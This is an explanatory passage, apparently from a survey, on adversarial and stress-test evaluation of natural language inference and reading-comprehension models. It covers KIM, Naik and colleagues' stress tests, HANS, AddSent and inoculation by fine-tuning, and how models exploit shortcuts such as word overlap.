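KIM gives a more direct test of whether the models lacked knowledge. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017) describes five numbers that KIM receives for each pair of words, one from each sentence. The first is 1 for synonyms, and the second is 1 for opposites. The next two measure whether one word is a more general term for the other, with a value of 1 − n/8 for words n steps apart in WordNet's hierarchy. "Dog" is one step below "canid", which gives 0.875. The fifth is 1 for different words directly under the same WordNet term, such as "wheat" and "corn", which are both cereals.

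KIM uses these numbers at three stages. It first adds a bonus to the matching score of related words, which makes it more likely to compare them. It then includes their relation in the comparison, and finally gives related words more weight when it combines the comparisons into a label. The second stage helped most. ESIM scored 62.4% on the ordinary test when trained on only 0.8% of SNLI's training data, and adding WordNet at the second stage alone raised this to 70.3%.

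When both models are trained on all the data, KIM beats ESIM by less than a point on SNLI but by 17.9 points on the one-word test. The two models have nearly the same design and the same training examples, so much of ESIM's failure must come from missing information about how words are related.

KIM beat ESIM by only 4 points on the 706 pairs whose opposites Glockner and colleagues took from WordNet, even though those pairs might have given it an unfair advantage. Its lead was 33 points on drinks and 45 on countries.

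However, KIM scored only 5.0% on the planet pairs, even though WordNet contains enough information to label all of them correctly. Li and colleagues found a similar failure when "South Korean" was changed to "North Korean". WordNet relates "north" to "south", but KIM gave the pair too little attention.

Pretrained models soon made the WordNet lookup unnecessary. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, trained BERT on MultiNLI and reported 92.2% for the smaller model and 94.2% for the larger one, about the human level. Li and colleagues got a similar result for BERT with SNLI alone. It detected 93% of the contradictions, compared with 73% for the original GPT, also a pretrained model, and 47% for ESIM. BERT also correctly classified "sun-lit" and "moon-lit" as contradictory, though the pair is missing from WordNet.

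A high score on this set doesn't guarantee consistent answers after a one-word change. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) replaced a word that occurs in both sentences of a problem with the same new word in each. For example, "girl" might become "boy" in both. The label and the word overlap stay the same, which makes this an easier test than Glockner and colleagues' set. Models scored about as well on average across all the new versions as they did on the originals. But when a problem counted as solved only if a model got more than about 60% of its versions right, every model scored lower than on the originals. A stricter count lowers the score of any model that makes scattered errors, but the versions differ so little that a model that can reliably make the inference should rarely change its answer.

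### The stress tests

Naik and colleagues read 100 errors that a stacked encoder model had made on MultiNLI and sorted them by likely cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13% and missing knowledge of the world for 12%, while 26% had no obvious cause. They then wrote programs that produce large numbers of examples for six kinds of difficulty, in three groups.

Competence tests require a model to reason about opposites or numbers. The antonymy test pairs "I love the Cinderella story" with "I hate the Cinderella story", which contradicts it. The numerical test uses sentences from algebra problems. For example, Tim having 350 pounds of cement entails that he has less than 750 pounds. Swapping the two sentences changes the label to neutral, because someone with less than 750 pounds need not have exactly 350.

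The noise test misspells one word of the hypothesis, either by swapping neighboring letters, as in "teh", or by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

Distraction tests add a tautology, a statement that is always true, to the premise or the hypothesis. The label stays the same because adding "and" plus a tautology to a sentence doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. For example, a premise about a country's uniquely turbulent past entails "The country's history has been turbulent", so it also entails "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true".

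The tautology is the counterpart of Jia and Liang's distractor sentence. But AddSent fits its sentence to the question and the model, while Naik and colleagues add the same phrase to every example, whatever its topic, and no model selects it. They use three versions:

- The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of its words that also occur in the premise.
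- The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- The length-mismatch test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise.

The next table gives accuracy in percent on MultiNLI's matched genres, except for the numerical test, which has no genres. Naik and colleagues tested four strong systems from 2017 and two simple baselines. The later results come from Aspillaga and colleagues.

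| Test | Six earlier models, average | Lowest to highest | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI | 70.5 | 63.5–74.2 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Antonymy | 16.2 | 6.3–36.4 | 64.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | 28.7 | 21.2–31.3 | 56.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| Word overlap | 53.3 | 47.2–58.3 | 61.2 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
| Negation | 47.2 | 39.5–52.4 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| Length mismatch | 52.8 | 48.0–63.7 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
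| Spelling errors | 61.6 | 51.1–68.3 | 79.5 | 83.5 | 85.3 |

### What the stress-test failures have in common

On the antonymy test, where the correct label is always "contradiction", five of the six earlier models scored well below the 33% expected from guessing. Not knowing opposites wouldn't by itself push scores below chance, so a misleading cue must also have been involved. Naik and colleagues found that about 86% of the errors were answers of "entailment", which again suggests that the cue was word overlap. Knowledge of opposites mattered too. Of the opposites that the best and worst models on this test both handled correctly, 89.8% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of those that both missed.

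The numerical test has the same problem, since the two sentences in each pair also share most of their words. In 78% of the errors that the best and worst models had in common, they wrongly answered "entailment". In most of the rest, they labeled true statements containing "more than" or "less than" as contradictions. Naik and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI's crowdworkers often used these phrases to write contradictions. The test therefore provides little evidence about arithmetic ability, because the models' errors followed the wording and not the quantities.

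Small score differences on this test are even less meaningful. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each of several models ten times with different random seeds. The highest and lowest scores on the numerical test differed by ten points, while scores on ordinary MultiNLI barely changed. The test's examples are so similar that a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together. The one-point difference between RoBERTa and XLNet in the table could easily be due to chance.

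The distraction results are harder to explain. Naik and colleagues found that the negation test made models wrongly answer "neutral" more often, as did the word-overlap test. It did not make them answer "contradiction" more often, which would be expected if they had simply learned that "not" signals contradiction. Naik and colleagues conclude that the extra words made the sentences look less alike, and that this mattered more than the negation.

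The word-overlap explanation does not fit the later models well. When Aspillaga and colleagues added one "and true is true" to the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points. Further repetitions brought it back almost to its original level, although each one lowered the word overlap further. The phrase did almost no damage in the premise, so its strangeness alone can't be the cause either. RoBERTa also mostly mistook neutral pairs for entailments, while BERT and XLNet mostly made the opposite mistake. Perhaps a model treats a single tautology at the end of a hypothesis as another claim to check but treats five as filler, though nobody has tested this.

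People handled the added phrases better than models did. Human labels matched the official ones on 91% of the word-overlap examples that Naik and colleagues checked and 85% of the length-mismatch examples, which is close to the usual agreement on MultiNLI. Chien and Kalita consider the tests artificial and perhaps less meaningful than tests of grammar, but they add that a robust system should be able to ignore a tautology. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a later collection of attacks on language models, reuses the tautologies only for some tasks because they can make a sentence less acceptable as English.

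The spelling test comes closest to isolating the effect of unfamiliar text. The stacked encoder, which relies on whole-word vectors, lost 23 points, while a model that also processes words letter by letter lost 5. But two other models that use whole-word vectors lost little, apparently because they average over all the words in a sentence, which dilutes the effect of one misspelled word.

Large language models do better on the stress tests but still make mistakes. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) gave GPT-4o eight solved SNLI examples in its prompt. It scored 91.0% on SNLI and 78.3% on a sample of the stress tests. When the examples included an explanation for each possible label, the stress-test score rose to 82.4%. Without explanations, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.8% on SNLI and 84.3% on the stress-test sample. Both models date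 from 2024. Some of the gap between the SNLI and stress-test scores may come from the change from SNLI's photo captions to MultiNLI's more varied sentences.

Newer models still use cues in the wording. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from MultiNLI examples, which often leaves too little for a person to judge. Seven language models that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 70% of their accuracy above chance. The models might have memorized such an old dataset, so the researchers also prepared 368 new pairs from text written after September 1, 2026. Some pairs followed MultiNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. With the nouns removed, all eight models tested, including one that reasons before answering, kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. When the researchers instead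 removed function words, such as "not", which carry many of the cues, the models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs that avoided MultiNLI's cues.

### Reversing who did what

A hypothesis can also mislead a model without any new content words. In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) made what they call passive reversals from entailed SNLI hypotheses such as "A woman is using a large umbrella". Their program put each hypothesis into the passive, which keeps the meaning ("A large umbrella is being used by a woman"), then swapped the two noun phrases to make a contradiction ("A woman is being used by a large umbrella").

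After training on SNLI, Decomposable Attention, ESIM and the original GPT scored between 81% and 84% on the ordinary passives, so unfamiliarity with the passive does not explain their scores of 1.1%, 1.4% and 5.4% on the reversals. The models evidently relied on shared words and ignored which noun performed the action.

Extra training on passives and reversals raised accuracy on the reversals to about 98% for ESIM and 99% for GPT, but this doesn't prove that the models had learned the grammar. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the same data recognized 96% of the reversals, because a reversed sentence can be implausible even without its premise, as when an umbrella uses a person.

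Kim and colleagues therefore also exchanged people's names, which are usually plausible in either order. For example, they changed the claim that Lois Lane's name came from Lola Lane's to say that Lola's came from Lois's. The hypothesis-only classifier got 16% of these right, and the three full models scored between 0% and 4% at first. Extra training raised GPT to 75%, ESIM to 62% and Decomposable Attention to only 14%. The test has only 69 examples. Decomposable Attention gives the same output for any word order, so more training can't teach it to distinguish the two claims about the Lanes.

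## HANS: a test aimed at three shortcuts

Kim and colleagues' reversals showed that inference models could ignore who did what, but the test covered few kinds of sentence, and some reversals were so absurd that they gave away the label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a broader test called HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. They wrote down three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that they expected models to learn from data like MultiNLI, then produced sentence pairs on which each heuristic gives the wrong label. Like Jia and Liang with AddOneSent, they did not use any model's errors to choose the examples.

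### The three heuristics

A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", so the model predicts entailment, even though the actor paid the doctor.

The subsequence heuristic treats any unbroken run of words in the premise as entailed. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the run "the actor danced", but the doctor did the dancing.

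The constituent heuristic applies only to runs of words that form a grammatical unit, such as a clause. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran", "the artist slept" is a complete clause, but it states a condition, so the premise doesn't establish whether the artist slept.

Each heuristic is a special case of the one before it, since a clause in the premise is an unbroken run of words, and any such run uses only the premise's words. McCoy and colleagues kept the test cases for each heuristic separate. For example, the hypothesis in an overlap pair is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

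### Why MultiNLI encourages them

All three heuristics usually give the correct label on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs each one applies to. The overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
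| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions may do little to keep a model from learning the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly by learning that a dropped "not" means contradiction, and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else.

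Complete overlap is rare, though. The 2,419 pairs in the first row make up only 0.6% of MultiNLI's training set, so models may have learned a looser rule that more shared words make entailment more likely. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found evidence for this. They had GPT-4o rewrite MultiNLI pairs so that each pair shared fewer words but kept its label. Both BERT and RoBERTa then gave entailment a lower probability. Many rewrites also removed other cues, so shared words may not account for the whole effect.

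In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on machine-written pairs in which every entailed hypothesis used only the premise's words and no other hypothesis did. Its accuracy on HANS pairs with complete overlap but no entailment dropped toward zero during training. Ordinary machine-written pairs, in which the link between overlap and entailment was only slightly stronger than in MultiNLI, had no consistent effect.

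### Thirty templates and two labels

McCoy and colleagues generated the pairs from templates, which fix the structure of both sentences and leave slots for words. One subsequence template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It can produce "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

Each heuristic has ten templates, and it gives the right label for five of them and the wrong label for the other five. Each template has 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them labeled entailment.

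Every noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject of every verb and a plausible object of every transitive verb. A doctor can visit a lawyer or the reverse, so a model can't guess the label from a strange hypothesis, as it could in Kim and colleagues' umbrella example. The researchers also checked that models had a chance to learn the grammar. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model that had only seen "believed" followed by a person couldn't be expected to know this. For templates that depend on such a construction, they used only verbs that appear in it at least 50 times in MultiNLI.

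HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, take the premise "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral", but most readers would take the premise to imply that the actor did not, which suggests "contradiction".

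Models trained on MultiNLI still choose among three labels. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest probability and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, its answer counts as entailment, although the other two add up to 0.60. Such cases hardly affected the results, because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability. Merging neutral and contradiction before training also made little difference.

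### Near-total failure behind a score of 50%

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI: Decomposable Attention, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, which builds its representation of a sentence phrase by phrase, following a grammatical analysis. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column averages the six HANS columns, which cover equal numbers of pairs.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
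|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

The four models almost always answer "entailment", but the overall accuracy in the last column can't distinguish this from guessing. Because half the pairs are entailed, overall accuracy is (E + N) / 2, where E is the accuracy on entailed pairs and N the accuracy on the others. Always answering "entailment" gives E = 100% and N = 0%, which averages 50%, the same as tossing a coin (E = N = 50%).

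Models can also reach a similar average by failing in the opposite direction. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained BERT on MultiNLI with and without an added graph of each sentence's meaning, written out as text. HANS accuracy was 52% without the graphs and 47% with them. But the models without graphs answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs, and the models with graphs did so for only about 13%. These figures imply that the models without graphs got about 97% of the entailed pairs and 7% of the others right, while the models with graphs got about 10% and 84% right.

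BERT's few successes in the original test were concentrated in certain templates. For sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly labeled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed 49% of the time, but it never labeled "The lawyer danced" as not entailed. It also scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

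BERT could probably tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, and they argue that MultiNLI had not taught it to use this knowledge for inference. BERT's near-perfect HANS scores after training on similar pairs also suggest it was capable of the task. A model's design matters too, since SPINN did better than Decomposable Attention and ESIM on subsequence and constituent pairs after the same training.

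### People on the same sentences

Ninety-five crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. In an earlier study, workers from the same online marketplace scored 92% on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for ordinary readers as well. The 76% comes from the more careful workers, because the researchers discarded another 105 who missed at least one of ten very easy control questions.

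Some HANS sentences are of a kind known to mislead people. In an earlier experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. HANS includes the similar sentence "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which does not entail "The actors presented the doctors".

The workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). BERT scored 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on non-entailed ones, a gap that confusing sentences can't explain.

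### One hundred copies of BERT

The original test used one trained copy of BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. All 100 started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MultiNLI training set. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which chooses the label. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the HANS rows cover only pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

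| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped (part of overlap) | 0 | 19 | 66 |

On MultiNLI, two copies gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the examples. The copies were hard to tell apart by their MultiNLI results, yet some rejected most of the swapped pairs and others rejected none.

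McCoy and colleagues think that many settings of the model's parameters fit MultiNLI about equally well, so small random differences decide which one training reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies with high and low overlap scores lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of parameter settings that all fit the training data well, with worse settings around it.

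The single copy in the original test scored 0% on swapped pairs, but another copy trained in the same way scored 66%, so the first result does not show that BERT cannot learn the difference between subject and object from MultiNLI. Ordinary training on MultiNLI still did not make BERT reliable on any of the three shortcuts. The highest scores among the 100 copies were 55% for overlap, 14% for subsequence and 24% for constituent pairs.

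Random variation is a bigger problem when researchers compare training methods. The overlap scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. If two methods are equally good and each is tried once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points, so a gain of 15 points could easily be luck. Averaging the scores of ten copies per method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 5 points.

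HANS scores can vary even after averaging over seeds. The 100 copies averaged 57% on all of HANS, but when Min and colleagues followed the same recipe, their ten copies averaged 52%. They suggest that newer hardware and software may change the trained models slightly. They also found that training for more than ten passes over the data, instead of the usual three, raised HANS scores significantly.

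### Training against the shortcuts

HANS soon became a standard test for debiasing methods, which try to stop a model from relying on shortcuts. Some change the training data, for example by adding HANS-like pairs or removing predictable examples, as AFLite does. Others change how much the model learns from each example.

A common method of the second kind is the product of experts. Researchers first train a simple model that uses only the suspected shortcuts. While the main model trains, they multiply its probabilities by the simple model's and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label one third, so the combined probabilities equal the simple model's. If the simple model gives the correct label 0.90, training on the example changes the main model only a little. If it gives the correct label only 0.05, the example pushes the main model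 strongly towards using other evidence. At test time, researchers use the main model alone.

The simple model needs a list of shortcuts, which researchers had usually written by hand. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this step in UNMASK. A language model proposes patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether more than half of the shorter sentence's words occur in the other sentence. UNMASK uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label, then uses rewritten examples to find which of those the trained model uses. It found both word overlap and negation without being told what to look for.

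The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds. LEACE, another debiasing method, erases information about the shortcuts from the model's internal representation.

| Model and training | Entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | over 97 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | over 97 | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
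| BERT, LEACE | 72.2 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 34.3 | 57.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | over 97 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | over 97 | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| RoBERTa, LEACE | 59.0 | 94.9 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 71.6 |

With a product of experts, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while its MultiNLI accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 83.7%. The 54.3% is an average of three seeds, which scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. The 45-point gain has a standard error of about 12 points, so the method very probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. With simpler lists of shortcuts, accuracy reached about 40%, but each list was tested with only one seed. Ravuru and Srivastava caution against drawing strong conclusions from that comparison, since one of the product-of-experts seeds scored lower.

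RoBERTa with ordinary training did better on overlap pairs than BERT did with any debiasing method tested. RoBERTa's pretraining evidently helped a great deal with word order, but the model still labeled most of the false subsequences as entailed.

The LEACE results show why accuracy on entailed pairs should be reported separately. LEACE gave RoBERTa the highest scores on all three kinds of non-entailed pairs, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 59.0%. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model answering "non-entailment" more often, and its overall score was lower than with ordinary training.

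### Larger language models

Researchers can also fine-tune larger models (train them further on labeled examples), but HANS scores are hard to interpret when the training set is very small. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tuned seven models with up to 32 billion parameters on 32 SNLI examples, and their average HANS scores ranged from 50% to 57%. Most had barely learned SNLI itself, so their HANS scores are weak evidence about whether they use shortcuts. The exception was OPT with 13 billion parameters, which reached 83% on SNLI but only 57% on HANS.

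Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without fine-tuning it, whether each hypothesis followed from its premise. It scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS. With five solved examples in the prompt, it still scored 82% on HANS. The MultiNLI score is not comparable with BERT's 84%, because GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no.

GPT-4o's 82% is well above the scores of the fine-tuned BERT models, but Min and colleagues do not give separate accuracies for entailed and non-entailed pairs. The same average could come from 82% on both or from 100% on one and 64% on the other. When they added the meaning graphs to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87% while its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. With the graphs, GPT-4o answered "no" more often on both datasets, apparently because they exaggerated small differences in wording, and on HANS alone this would have looked like better reasoning.

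## What happens when models train on the adversarial examples

Most of the models that failed on distractor sentences, stress tests and HANS had been trained only on ordinary data, so training on examples like those in the tests might fix the failures. If scores rise, further tests are needed to tell whether the models have improved at comprehension and inference in general or have only learned patterns specific to the adversarial examples.

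### BiDAF learns to recognize AddSent

Jia and Liang trained a model on adversarial examples made with AddSent, their program that turns a question into a misleading sentence. Running the full procedure on the whole SQuAD training set would have cost too much, so they skipped the crowdworkers and used the program's raw sentences. They trained one single-model BiDAF from scratch on the original examples plus copies with a misleading sentence added to the end of the passage, and a second on the original examples alone. The table gives F1 scores for both.

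| Test | Trained on ordinary data | Trained with AddSent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

On AddSent, the retrained model came within five points of its score on the original paragraphs. Jia and Liang then tested it on AddSentMod, a modified version that puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, so the fake person is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Neither change should matter to someone who understands the paragraph, but the retrained model scored only 39.2, about five points better than the model that had never trained on distractors.

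Jia and Liang concluded that BiDAF had learned two shortcuts. It ignored the last sentence, where every training distractor had been, and it rejected AddSent's small set of fake answers. But it can't have ignored every last sentence, because some ordinary paragraphs have their answer there and its score on ordinary questions fell by less than a point. More likely, it ignored last sentences that resembled AddSent's distractors.

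### Varying the position and the fake answers

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so Jia and Liang's result doesn't show which shortcut mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested the two separately with BSAE, a stronger version of BiDAF with pretrained word representations. Their AddSentPrepend test moves the distractor to the beginning but keeps the usual fake answers, and their AddSentRandom test puts it in a random place.

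They also wrote AddSentDiverse, a version of AddSent for making training data. It inserts each distractor at a random position, so the correct answer is about as likely to be near the beginning or end of a paragraph as in SQuAD. It picks each fake answer at random from other answers of the same type in SQuAD's training set, so a name that is wrong in one paragraph may be right in another. The table gives F1 scores, and adversarial examples made up 20% of the training data for its last two rows.

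| Training data | Original paragraphs | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5, so position was the more important shortcut. The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored between 76 and 78 on all four adversarial tests. It did slightly worse than the AddSent-trained model on AddSent itself, the one test where both shortcuts work.

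A model can learn the position shortcut whether the distractors come at the start or the end of the passage. When Wang and Bansal put every training distractor at the beginning, BSAE scored 79.8 on AddSentPrepend but only 60.2 on AddSent. Putting them all in the middle worked almost as well as random placement, with about 74 to 75 on both tests. Varying the fake answers had a smaller effect. When trained with random positions but AddSent's usual fake answers, the model lost 3.7 points on a test with different fake answers, compared with 0.4 when trained with varied ones.

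Wang and Bansal also gave BSAE two extra signals for each word, showing whether the other text (the question or the paragraph) contains a synonym or an antonym of it, according to WordNet. They argue that a model needs adversarial training to use this information. The signals raised the score on ordinary questions by a point only in the adversarially trained model, but they raised the AddSent score by about two points with or without adversarial training. Of the errors the best model still made on AddSent, a third were answers from the distractor, while 64% were on questions it also got wrong without the distractor.

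All of these tests build their distractors with AddSent's rules for changing a question and turning it into a statement. The results show that BSAE can learn to reject such sentences wherever they appear, but they are not evidence that it would reject distractors written another way.

### A high score in 2026, and what the model had already seen

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained two versions of ELECTRA on a mix of about 80% ordinary SQuAD data and 20% AddSent data. The version with 110 million parameters improved from 68.9% to 88.4% exact match on AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.0% on ordinary questions. The version with 14 million parameters improved from 54.0% to 66.6% on AddSent but fell from 78.2% to 62.9% on ordinary questions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn both.

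These scores would be good evidence of a repair if the test questions and paragraphs were new to the models. The paper does not describe how the researchers separated training from test data, but they probably trained on one half of the public copy of AddSent, Hugging Face's *squad adversarial*, and tested on the other. That copy has 3,560 entries. They trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, and every AddSent score they report after adversarial training corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780. For example, 88.43% is 1,574 correct.

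That file has up to five altered versions of each question's paragraph. If the researchers divided the entries at random, many questions ended up in both halves. If a question has four entries and one is in the test half, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training half is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. The model would then have trained on the same question, paragraph and correct answer, with only the distractor worded differently.

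The ordinary training examples may also overlap with the test. In one place the paper gives their number as 10,570, which is the size of SQuAD's development set according to *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). Jia and Liang took AddSent's questions from that set. This evidence is weaker because the paper elsewhere uses 10,570 for the whole mix. Training on the development set could explain why the larger model improved on ordinary questions, but not why the smaller one got so much worse.

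The gain to 88.4% is therefore weak evidence that training on AddSent helps with new questions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also did not test their models on a changed adversary such as AddSentMod, so the models may have learned the same shortcuts as BiDAF. When the researchers added about 715 training examples with other kinds of distractors, the larger model's AddSent score fell slightly, to 86.1%. The drop doesn't show that the added variety was useless, since Wang and Bansal saw a similar small loss alongside large gains on changed tests.

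### Inoculation with a few examples

Large amounts of adversarial data can teach a model a great deal, including the adversary's habits. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, asked how much a model gains from a small amount. They call the test set that a model fails a challenge set, and their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the original data, then test it on the original test set and the challenge set. The difference between the scores is the performance gap.
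2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples that are not in the test. Stop when the score on the original development set has not improved for five passes over the data.
3. Test the model on both sets again.

Liu and colleagues describe three possible outcomes. If the gap closes and the original score stays high, the model could do the task, and the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the problem is probably in the model. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict. For example, a word may be associated with one label in the original data and another in the challenge set.

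They took five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests and Jia and Liang's distractor data, and used up to 1,000 examples from each. The inference models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, had trained on MultiNLI. The reading models were BiDAF and QANet.

| Challenge set | Effect of a few examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Gap closes |
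| Negation | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Gap closes |
| Spelling errors | No substantial gain for either model | Gap stays |
| Length mismatch | No substantial gain for either model | Gap stays |
| Numerical reasoning | ESIM closes the whole gap with 100 examples, Decomposable Attention with 750 | Original score falls |
| Distractor sentences | BiDAF closes over 60% of the gap with 400 examples | Original score falls |

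One hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set, far too few to teach ESIM how negation works in general. But every hypothesis in the negation test ends in "and false is not true", so the model only has to learn to ignore that phrase. Similarly, it only has to learn to ignore "and true is true" in the word-overlap test. Liu and colleagues conclude that these two tests were hard because the training data had gaps that were easy to fill, not because the models were unable to understand the sentences.

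ESIM's quick success on the numerical test is more surprising, because 100 examples seem too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that most of the test can be solved without comparing any numbers. They wrote three rules that look only for "more than" or "less than". If neither sentence contains one of these phrases, the answer is "contradiction". Otherwise, the answer is "neutral" or "entailment", depending on which sentence contains it. These rules correctly label 6,233 of the 7,596 examples, or 82%.

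The rules may also explain why the models' MultiNLI scores fell. Naik and colleagues suggested that MultiNLI's writers often used "more than" and "less than" in contradictions. In the numerical test, 95% of the pairs with one of these phrases in the hypothesis are neutral, so a model that adapts to the test may have to unlearn a pattern that was useful on MultiNLI.

BiDAF's score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7% after inoculation, and QANet showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues think the models again learned that the distractor is always the last sentence. But Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF lost less than a point on ordinary questions. They had trained it on ordinary and altered paragraphs together, while Liu and colleagues continued training their models on altered paragraphs alone. Mixing in ordinary examples might therefore have prevented some of the loss.

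The loss also occurs with alterations other than distractor sentences. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) inoculated RoBERTa on a task in which a model judges statements about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its scores on the harder altered tests, including one with counterfactual tables, but lowered its scores on the original tests.

The results are harder to interpret for the two test sets where the gap remained after training. On the length-mismatch test, ESIM had been only 2.5 points below its original score, so there was little gap to close. On the spelling test, even a version of ESIM that also processes words letter by letter did not improve, so unfamiliar whole words can't be the only problem. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the one with the best challenge score, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing.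 But no model was trained on more than 1,000 adversarial examples, and training on many more may produce an improvement.

Researchers also learn little from inoculation when one label dominates a challenge set. Liu and colleagues therefore left out Naik and colleagues' antonym test, on which a model could get a perfect score by always answering "contradiction".

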